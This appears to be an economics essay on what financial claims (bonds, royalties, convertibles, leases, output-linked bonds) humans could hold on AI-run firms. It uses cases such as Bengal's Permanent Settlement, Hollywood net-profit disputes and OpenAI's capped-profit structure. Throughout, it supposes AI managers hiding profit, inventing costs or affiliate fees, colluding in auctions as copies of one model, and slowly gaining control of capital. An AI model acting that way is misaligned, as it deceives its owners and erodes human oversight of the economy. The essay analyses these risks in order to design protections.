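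The East India Company then auctioned the right to collect the revenue, to find out what the land was worth. But the winners were often wealthy outsiders, and the zamindars had enough local power to obstruct them. The auctions raised less money than the Company expected, and the income was unsteady. Auctioning the right to manage an AI-run firm may likewise fail to show what the firm can earn, because the current manager may be able to make the firm unworkable for anyone else.

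Warren Hastings, the governor general, wanted to collect more data before agreeing to permanent terms. In 1776 he had two junior officials and a few local assistants to collect it, in a region of about forty million people. His rival Philip Francis preferred a low, stable tax that would give zamindars a reason to pay. Critics of a full survey thought it would cost too much and would prompt the zamindars to hide even more.

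The Company eventually got a payment it could collect without knowing what the land produced. The table combines figures from Nagar (2026), *The Myth of Extractive Indian Landlordism*, that show what this cost the state by 1939. The figures for the 1790s are rough estimates.

| | 1790s | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed land tax | 20 million rupees | 20 million rupees |
| Land under cultivation | 19 million acres | 29 million acres |
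| Total rents from tenants | 53 million rupees | 128 million rupees |
| Tax as a share of rents | 37% | 16% |

Even these figures understate the loss, because tenants' rents had fallen far behind the value of the crops. In 1939 an average acre produced about 49 rupees' worth of crops, and the state's tax took about 0.7 rupees of that, or 1.4%.

The zamindars did not get most of the gain either. They had let much of their land on permanent leases for fixed sums of money. The average rent rose from about 2.8 rupees an acre in the 1790s to 3.3 in the 1930s. By the twentieth century, the rent bought less than a third as much rice as it had at the start of the nineteenth. In 1939 these tenants paid rent equal to only about 7% of their crop, and many sublet land at much higher rates.

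Nagar compares the landlords' rights to bonds. Absentee landlords didn't need to know anything about the land as long as they received the rent, but any extra income went to the last person in the chain with a permanent lease. That person was the economic owner, whatever title official records gave the zamindar. In a worked example of an estate with six farmers, the zamindar receives about 8% of the rental income and ordinary permanent tenants receive 57%.

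Nagar disagrees with most historians, who describe the zamindars as exploitative. Banglapedia's *Permanent Settlement, The* stresses that the 1793 agreement did not give cultivators the fixed rate it gave landholders. Nagar replies that custom, contracts and the courts protected many tenants anyway. Historians also disagree about how heavy the tax was at first. Roy thinks it exceeded what most zamindars could pay, while Nagar puts it closer to a third of their income. On either view, the state gave up its claim on growth, and in Nagar's account the landlords did too.

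Inflation caused much of the loss, and indexing the tax would have prevented that part. But even an indexed tax would have raised nothing extra from the ten million acres that farmers later brought under cultivation.

### Who would own the residual?

In Bengal, the residual seems to have gone to millions of peasants, which nobody had planned. If humans held only bonds in AI-run firms, the residual might go to far fewer people, or to none.

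Most of the economy could be at stake. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Computing hardware, robots and other physical capital then become the main limit on production, and their share of income rises towards 100%. Policies that don't redistribute this capital or the income from it would do little to reduce inequality.

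Founders and large investors are the most obvious owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that American share ownership is already extremely unequal. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything, is well over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. If full automation made nearly all income come from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

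This may be worse when firms are hard to check. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, which Trammell attributes mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Small investors can't investigate such firms, so they offer less for the shares than large investors who can. If AI-run firms were even harder to check, many might never sell shares to the public, and people could end up with bonds because they weren't offered shares.

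AI systems could also own the residual. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, which would allow the systems to buy shares openly. The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects value to leak to AI systems even if humans start out owning all the capital, because the AI systems will manage it and understand it better than humans do.

Hiding even a small share of profit could eventually give AI managers control. Suppose humans own firms that earn 10% a year on their assets, and AI managers hide a tenth of the profit and reinvest it at the same return. If humans also reinvest everything, the AI managers will own more than the humans after about 76 years. If humans spend 3% of their wealth each year, it will take about 44 years.

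Bonds can transfer control much faster than this. If the firms earn 10% on the same assets, and humans lend them at 3% and spend the interest, humans receive 30% of the profit. Whoever owns the residual gets the other 70%, just as if a manager were hiding that share. If that owner reinvests it, they will have more capital than the humans within ten years.

If competition forced firms to pay 9% on new bonds, however, human bondholders would receive, without checking the accounts, as much as shareholders whose managers hid a tenth of the profit. The bondholders still wouldn't get votes, and residual owners could use their growing wealth to influence the governments that enforce bondholders' contracts.

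Third, the state could own the residual, perhaps through a public fund, while citizens hold bonds or receive fixed payments. Voters would then have some indirect control over the firms but, as with basic income, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their labour.

Trammell thinks democracy could survive this loss of economic power if people found other ways to keep real power widely shared. In the same essay, he suggests that redistribution might get easier, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. He favours spreading ownership of capital, because the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is presumably to prevent a concentration of power. Income from bonds would not by itself prevent that concentration.

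For countries without large AI firms, most of the residual might go abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among a country's own people is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains. But which of them takes the gains could greatly affect who controls the economy and whether anyone would respect the remaining human claims.

### Does a shrinking share matter?

A bondholder's share of the economy can fall sharply without the bondholder becoming poorer. Someone with an indexed income of 100 a year can still buy what 100 buys today after the economy has grown 17 times. If AI also makes medicine, education and entertainment much better or cheaper, that person may live far better than now. The inequality measures Growiec and colleagues use do not reflect this, because they are designed to exclude growth that raises everyone's income in proportion.

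Trammell distinguishes between people who care how their future wealth compares with others' and people who care how much they have in absolute terms. The second group might tolerate losing most of a vast increase in wealth, but losing their current income would be a disaster. They would still have reason to care about relative wealth if richer owners bid up the price of land or bought enough political influence to cancel the bonds this group held.

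How much risk humans should take for a share of the growth depends on how much they value extra money. Suppose they can choose between a safe income of 100 and shares that will pay either 1,745 or 10. The higher figure is what 100 becomes if it keeps pace with 10% annual growth for 30 years, and the lower is what they get if the manager hides nearly everything. In the standard model, the coefficient θ from the interest-rate formula also measures caution about risk.

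| Attitude to extra money | How likely the shares must be to pay 1,745 |
|---|---|
| A dollar is worth the same to rich and poor (θ = 0) | 5% |
| Each doubling of income is worth the same (θ = 1) | 45% |
| More cautious (θ = 2) | 91% |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take the shares even if they will probably fail. A cautious person who would be left with 10 if the shares failed should want to be more than 90% sure they will succeed. People with other savings could reasonably accept worse odds.

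These sensible choices could still change who owns the world. Trammell explains that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to investors who take about as much risk as someone with θ = 1. If most people were more cautious than that and chose bonds, they might live comfortably while control passed to bolder investors, human or AI.

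## Can one claim give both protection and a share of growth?

Investors who want some protection from dishonest managers and some of the growth can hold both bonds and shares. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100 a year after all its fixed payments. The table compares four claims on the firm that each pay 50 in an ordinary year. All figures are in today's money.

| What happens | 50 fixed | 50 indexed | Half the equity | 25 indexed plus a quarter of the equity |
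|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Profit rises tenfold, honestly reported | 50 | 50 | 500 | 275 |
| Profit rises tenfold, 95% hidden | 50 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| All prices triple | 16.7 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Default, creditors recover 30% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

The mixed claim always pays the average of the indexed claim and the equity, so a wrong guess about the manager costs less. If the manager turned out to be honest, a holder of the indexed claim would miss out on 450 a year, while a holder of the mixed claim would miss out on 225. But the break-even hidden share after tenfold growth is still 90%, the same as for equity alone.

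An investor can get both protection and a share of growth without a special contract by splitting their money evenly between bonds and shares. (Clark's model also combined debt with equity, but to encourage the manager's effort.) A single contract can improve on this mixture only if it changes what the holder has to check or how the manager behaves.

### Royalties on revenue

A royalty is a share of a firm's revenue before costs. The holder has to verify sales but can ignore the firm's spending.

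Suppose a firm has annual sales of 500, pays 10% of sales (50) as a royalty and has other costs of 350, which leaves a profit of 100. If the manager invents costs of 90, reported profit falls to 10 and the royalty stays at 50. If the manager instead hides 100 of sales, reported profit again falls by 90%, to 10, but the royalty falls by only 20%, to 40.

Hollywood studios have long offered both kinds of claim. The biggest stars get a percentage of a film's gross receipts, while writers and producers often get a percentage of its "net profits". *The Net Profits Puzzle* (Goldberg, 1997) gives the accounts to the end of 1989 for *Coming to America*, a hit comedy starring Eddie Murphy.

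| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Paramount's receipts | 125 |
| Production costs | −47 |
| Distribution costs | −36 |
| Distribution fees | −42 |
| Gross shares for Murphy and the director | −11 |
| Interest | −6 |
| Net profit (the items do not quite add up because of rounding) | −18 |

Murphy was entitled to 15% of the gross and had received an $8 million advance plus about $10 million more. The humorist Art Buchwald, whose story the film used, was entitled to 1.5% of the net profits and so got nothing from them. The distribution fee was a percentage of receipts that the studio charged for its own services. It did not correspond to any particular cost, and it grew as the film sold more tickets.

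Buchwald and his producer, Alain Bernheim, sued Paramount. The judge found that the film was based on Buchwald's story, and later held that seven parts of the net-profit formula were unconscionable. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood's Ledger Domain* (1991) describes one of them, under which Paramount added 15% for its own overhead to a bill that already included 15% for the overhead of Murphy's company. The court awarded the two men $900,000 in total, and they reportedly settled for $825,000 during the appeal. Verifying their claim in court cost an estimated $12 million in total, more than 14 times the settlement.

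Another California court rejected a similar claim over *Batman*. The film's producers knew how such contracts worked, and they conceded they could not show that the studio's overhead charges exceeded its real overhead.

Goldberg thinks net-profit deals are misnamed rather than fraudulent. Paramount had paid over $150 million to 89 people with such deals in the previous 15 years. People who sign up early accept that the studio may later add a star who gets paid before they do, because a star makes the project more valuable. In Goldberg's view, Buchwald did badly because the claims ahead of his were so large, and he would have done just as badly if Murphy had taken a flat fee of $18 million.

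An AI-run firm could eliminate its reported profit without a single false entry by agreeing to pay large fees to other firms that the same people or AI systems control. For outsiders, this is in some ways more worrying than fraud, because an honest auditor would confirm the accounts. A royalty avoids this problem because its holder gets paid before any of those fees.

But the parties still have to define revenue. Paramount received $45 million from video cassettes of *Coming to America* and counted only $9 million as the film's receipts, because the contract included 20% of video revenue. An AI-run firm could similarly sell its output cheaply to an affiliate, which would resell it at full price. Royalty holders could compare the firm's figures with what customers say they paid, although this would help less if the customers were AI-run firms too.

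Royalties also discourage some worthwhile sales. With a 10% royalty, a firm loses 5 by selling something for 100 that costs 95 to make. Similarly, Goldberg argues that a studio that gives away too much of a film's revenue has less reason to advertise it. This may be one reason royalties on gross receipts are hard to get. The entertainment lawyers Johnson and Johnson say in *One Sided World* that such royalties are increasingly uncommon.

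A royalty keeps up with profit only if revenue grows as fast. If the firm's sales triple to 1,500 while its other costs stay at 350, profit rises tenfold to 1,000 but the royalty rises only to 150. A royalty also depends on the firm's own prices, which may move very differently from the cost of living. If AI allowed the firm to cut its prices by 80% and sell four times as much, the royalty would fall by 20%. In a default, unpaid royalties are normally just another debt, and future ones are worth nothing if the firm stops selling. Holders are safer if the royalty is attached to an asset, such as an oil field, so that any new owner must keep paying it.

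OpenAI already pays Microsoft a royalty. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) reports that the rate is 20%, and Business Today (2026) reports that the cap is $38 billion. At that rate, the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue and then stop.

The new agreement also made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Under the earlier terms, the companies' obligations depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would have been far harder to verify than revenue. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it holds both a capped royalty and an uncapped share.

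### Convertible bonds, warrants and preferred shares

The holder of a convertible bond receives fixed interest and can exchange the bond for a set number of shares. Suppose a bond of 1,000 pays 30 a year and converts into 10 shares, which now trade at 80 each. The shares are worth only 800 in total, so it makes sense to keep the bond. If the share price rises to 800, the holder can convert and get shares worth 8,000. If an ordinary bond from the same firm would pay 50 a year, the holder gives up 20 a year for this chance.

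Until bondholders consider converting, they need to check only that the interest arrives. To decide whether to convert, they have to judge what the shares are worth, and after converting they depend on the firm's accounts like any other shareholder. A patient manager could report honestly until most bondholders had converted and then start hiding the profit. Holders could protect themselves by selling their new shares immediately, but only if buyers didn't expect the manager to do this.

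Warrants, rights to buy shares at a set price, reduce this danger. Someone who owns a bond with warrants can use the warrants and keep the bond, so only the money spent on shares is at risk. For a firm that people cannot audit, this seems better than a convertible, because convertible holders give up their protection just when the firm has become large and perhaps harder to check. Holders of either claim also need a term that stops the firm from reducing the value of their shares by issuing cheap ones to insiders.

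The right to convert can also discourage gambling. In the earlier example, a manager could choose between a sure 100 and an even chance of 0 or 190. With a debt of 30, the gamble gives the manager an average of 80, and the safe choice gives 70. If the lender could convert the debt into 28% of the firm, it would do so after a win and take about 53. The gamble would then give the manager an average of about 68, while the safe choice would still give 70, so the manager would prefer the safe choice.

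This works only if the lender can see that the gamble has paid off. If the manager won 190 but reported 100, the lender would have no reason to convert, since 28% of 100 is less than 30. The manager would again average 80 from gambling. The best argument for convertibles therefore depends on information that owners of an AI-run firm might lack.

Convertibles offer partial protection against inflation. If all prices tripled, including the firm's share price, the 1,000 owed on the bond would be worth at most about 333 in today's money, but the shares it converts into would still be worth 800. In a default, a holder who has not converted is a creditor, but often has no claim on any specific asset.

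Participating preferred shares pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, and then a fraction of the remaining profit. If the dividend is 25 and the fraction is a quarter, a profit of 100 gives the holder 43.75. Only the payment from the remaining profit keeps up with growth and inflation.

Preferred shares look similar to the mixed claim in the first table but give much weaker protection. A company that reports no profit can normally skip the preferred dividend without defaulting, so the shareholder cannot seize anything, whereas a bondholder owed 25 could. Some preferred shares let their holders elect directors after several missed dividends, which would help if those directors could replace an AI manager. If the firm fails, preferred shareholders get nothing until it has paid all its creditors.

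Investors in start-ups often use a version that pays out when the company is sold. If a company sells for 200, someone who invested 20 for a fifth of it might get the 20 back first and then a fifth of the remaining 180, for a total of 56. A sale price is much easier to verify than annual profit, as long as the buyer is independent. But an AI-run firm that could fund itself from its profits might never be sold.

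### OpenAI's capped returns

For six years, OpenAI limited its investors' gains instead of their losses. In its "capped-profit" company, each investor and employee agreed in advance to a maximum return (OpenAI, 2019). For the first investors this was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

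OpenAI's original nonprofit owned everything above the caps. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so in a sense it held the residual on the public's behalf. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. But the residual was worth nothing unless the company was extraordinarily successful, and the nonprofit would then have had to check the accounts when the company had the most to hide.

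The nonprofit relied on control to protect its claim. Its board ran the company, and only a minority of board members could have a financial stake. Those with a stake could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Someone also had to keep the caps in place. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years.

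OpenAI abolished the caps on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time.

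Suppose the old caps added up to $10 trillion. If OpenAI returned $5 trillion in total, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the old structure and $1.3 trillion with its current 26% share. If OpenAI returned $100 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $90 trillion under the old structure and $26 trillion under the current one. With these numbers, the old claim is worth more only if OpenAI returns more than about $13.5 trillion.

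The Foundation therefore gave up much of its claim on extreme success for a larger payment in more ordinary cases. It can also use the money sooner. Taylor (2025) says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now has a path to major resources before AGI arrives, and announces an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely extreme success was, which nobody can check. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* raised the question of fairness when early reports valued the planned stake at about $37.5 billion.

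A warrant restores part of what the Foundation gave up. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The higher the price, the more shares it receives. The Foundation only has to verify the share price on one date. But a company could lower its share price by paying a huge dividend shortly before that date, unless the warrant's terms adjusted for it.

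The public has no enforceable claim on any of this money, since the Foundation decides how to spend it. But the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, a power that holders of royalties and convertible bonds usually lack.

### Bonds linked to national output

A bond linked to national output pays more when the economy does well. The holder can share in growth without knowing what any particular firm earns or guessing which firms will do best.

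Panizza (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Value Recovery Instruments in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, explains why such bonds could benefit both sides. Suppose a country will be able to repay 110, 100 or 90, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If it promises a fixed 100, it will default in the worst case, and the damage from default will reduce what it can repay from 90 to 72. The bond is then worth 93 on average. A bond that pays 110, 100 or 90, depending on what the country can repay, is worth 100 on average because the country never defaults.

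Governments have mostly used these instruments to persuade creditors to accept losses on older debts. Mexico issued one linked to oil prices in 1989, and Costa Rica, Bulgaria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Argentina, Greece and Ukraine later issued others linked to GDP. They typically paid extra in good times without reducing payments in bad ones, so they did little to prevent defaults.

Argentina issued its GDP-linked securities in 2005 and 2010. They paid out for a given year only if GDP was above a level set in advance and had grown faster than planned. Total payments could not exceed 48% of the securities' face value. The market initially valued them at around $2.3 billion, but Argentina had paid nearly $10 billion by 2011, so investors who kept them did very well.

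Argentina then switched from 1993 prices to 2004 prices when it calculated its GDP for 2013, and concluded that it owed nothing for that year. Investors sued in London, where a judge ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) upheld the order.

According to the judgment, a government chooses which goods and services to count, how to weight them and when to change the base year. The change from 1993 to 2004 prices would have cut measured growth in 2008 from 6.76% to 3.10%. A government could therefore reduce its payments without inventing any figures. The investors also accused Argentina of acting in bad faith, but the trial judge decided the case on the wording of the contract and did not rule on this accusation.

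Greece and Ukraine have both moved to end their GDP-linked payments early. In May 2026, Greece won a ruling that it could buy back all of these securities, which could otherwise have paid out until 2042. Greek Reporter's *Greece Wins London Ruling on GDP-Linked Warrant Buyback* (2026) notes that some investors disputed Greece's right to buy them back and the price it calculated, and that they could still appeal.

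In December 2025, Ukraine exchanged its GDP-linked securities, with a face value of $2.6 billion, for about $3.5 billion of ordinary bonds. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* estimates that the securities could have cost Ukraine $6 billion to $20 billion by 2041. Ukrinform's *Public debt restructuring* reports that payments after 2025 would have had no upper limit, and that Ukraine's finance minister called the securities "toxic". Holders of over 99% of the securities supported the exchange, perhaps because a country at war might have been unable to pay more.

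Claims on growth that pay most in an extreme boom may be especially hard to keep. Argentina's securities had a cap from the start, Greece had an option to buy its securities back, and Microsoft accepted a cap on its royalty. OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its residual for ordinary shares before the residual had paid anything. Some of these deals may have been good for the holders, but people who buy a claim on explosive growth from AI-run firms should expect the firms to try to renegotiate it if that growth starts to look likely.

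An AI-run firm could also issue output-linked bonds, and it would have less power than a government to change the official figures. But its earnings might not keep up with the economy. If GDP rose tenfold, a payment of 50 would become 500, which would bankrupt a firm that still earned 100. Governments could make such payments more easily because they can tax the whole economy. Holders of output-linked government bonds would have to trust official statistics, though, and these would have the same weakness as a price index if AI-run firms produced most of the output. Inflation would also reduce what the payments could buy unless the bonds followed GDP at current prices.

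Suriname's 2023 debt restructuring linked payments to a narrower measure, the government's royalties from one oil project. Creditors receive up to 30% of these royalties after the first $100 million, up to a total of $787 million. Under the initial terms, all the royalties had to go into an offshore account. If Suriname broke the agreement, creditors could make it buy back their claim with money from that account. A similar arrangement might work for an AI-run firm. Customers would pay into an account at an independent bank, which would pass on the investors' share before the firm received the rest. Investors would then need to check only that customers were not paying the firm some other way.

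### Leasing land, power and chips to AI-run firms

People could also own things that AI-run firms need and lease them out for a fixed rent. Like the medieval lords, they would have to check the condition of the property during the lease, but they would get the property back when the lease ended and could reset the rent by auctioning each new lease.

The rent depends on how many firms compete. Suppose the value of a site to each bidder is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 200 a year. In an open auction, the price rises until the second-highest bidder drops out.

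| Independent bidders | Average rent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 5 | 133 |
| 10 | 164 |

With one bidder, the owner can still set a minimum rent. A minimum of 100 would bring in an average of 50, because the bidder would accept it half the time.

Ten AI-run firms might act as a single bidder if they ran copies of the same model and avoided bidding against one another. Owners would find this hard to detect, since low bids could also mean the site wasn't worth much. Owners could seek bids from firms that used different models or from human-run firms, although a human-run firm might not earn enough from the site to compete. The current lessee could also discourage rivals by adapting the site so that only its own systems could operate it.

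Owners must also be able to take the property back. Suppose the next-best bidder would pay 90 a year for a five-year lease, but removing the current lessee would take six months and cost 20. Replacing the lessee would net the owner 385, or 77 a year, so the lessee could refuse to pay more than 77. If removal worked only half the time, and the owner otherwise got nothing, that limit would fall to about 37.

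Repossession is easier if the owner keeps the property nearby. Someone who owns a data centre and rents out computing power can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, while someone who has delivered chips to a distant lessee has to go and get them. Cutting off a customer would still require the people or AI systems that operate the data centre to follow the owner's instructions.

When a firm goes bankrupt, property it leased generally still belongs to the landlord, so the firm's creditors cannot take it. The landlord might lose some unpaid rent but could then find another tenant. This is a major advantage over a bond, although the next tenant might pay much less if many firms failed at once.

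Shorter leases give the owner more of the growth in rents. If the market rent rises by 10% a year and the lease fixes the rent for the whole term, the owner gets about 82% of the total market rent over five years, 63% over ten and 35% over twenty. But short leases give firms little reason to invest in the site. The contract could tie the rent to a price index during the term to account for inflation, and the next auction could then adjust it for growth.

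Chips are much less suitable than land. If they cost 100 and are worthless after four years, the owner has to set aside 25 a year from the rent to replace them. An owner who spent all the rent would have nothing of value left after those four years.

A firm also won't pay much more to rent any of these assets than it would cost to do without the asset. If AI-run firms could build power stations cheaply, new stations would hold down the rent on existing ones. Rents might keep pace with growth only for assets that stayed scarce, such as well-located land or permission to connect to the grid, and nobody knows how scarce these would be in an economy run by AI. Owners would get little of the profit that came from better software.

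Most people do not own a data centre or a power station, so a public fund would probably have to buy the property and lease it out for them. Citizens could check the fund fairly easily if it published its leases and auction results. The fund would also need to resist selling. A firm that expected rents to rise quickly could offer a price that looked generous to people who did not expect this. If they accepted, they would have no property to lease when rents rose.
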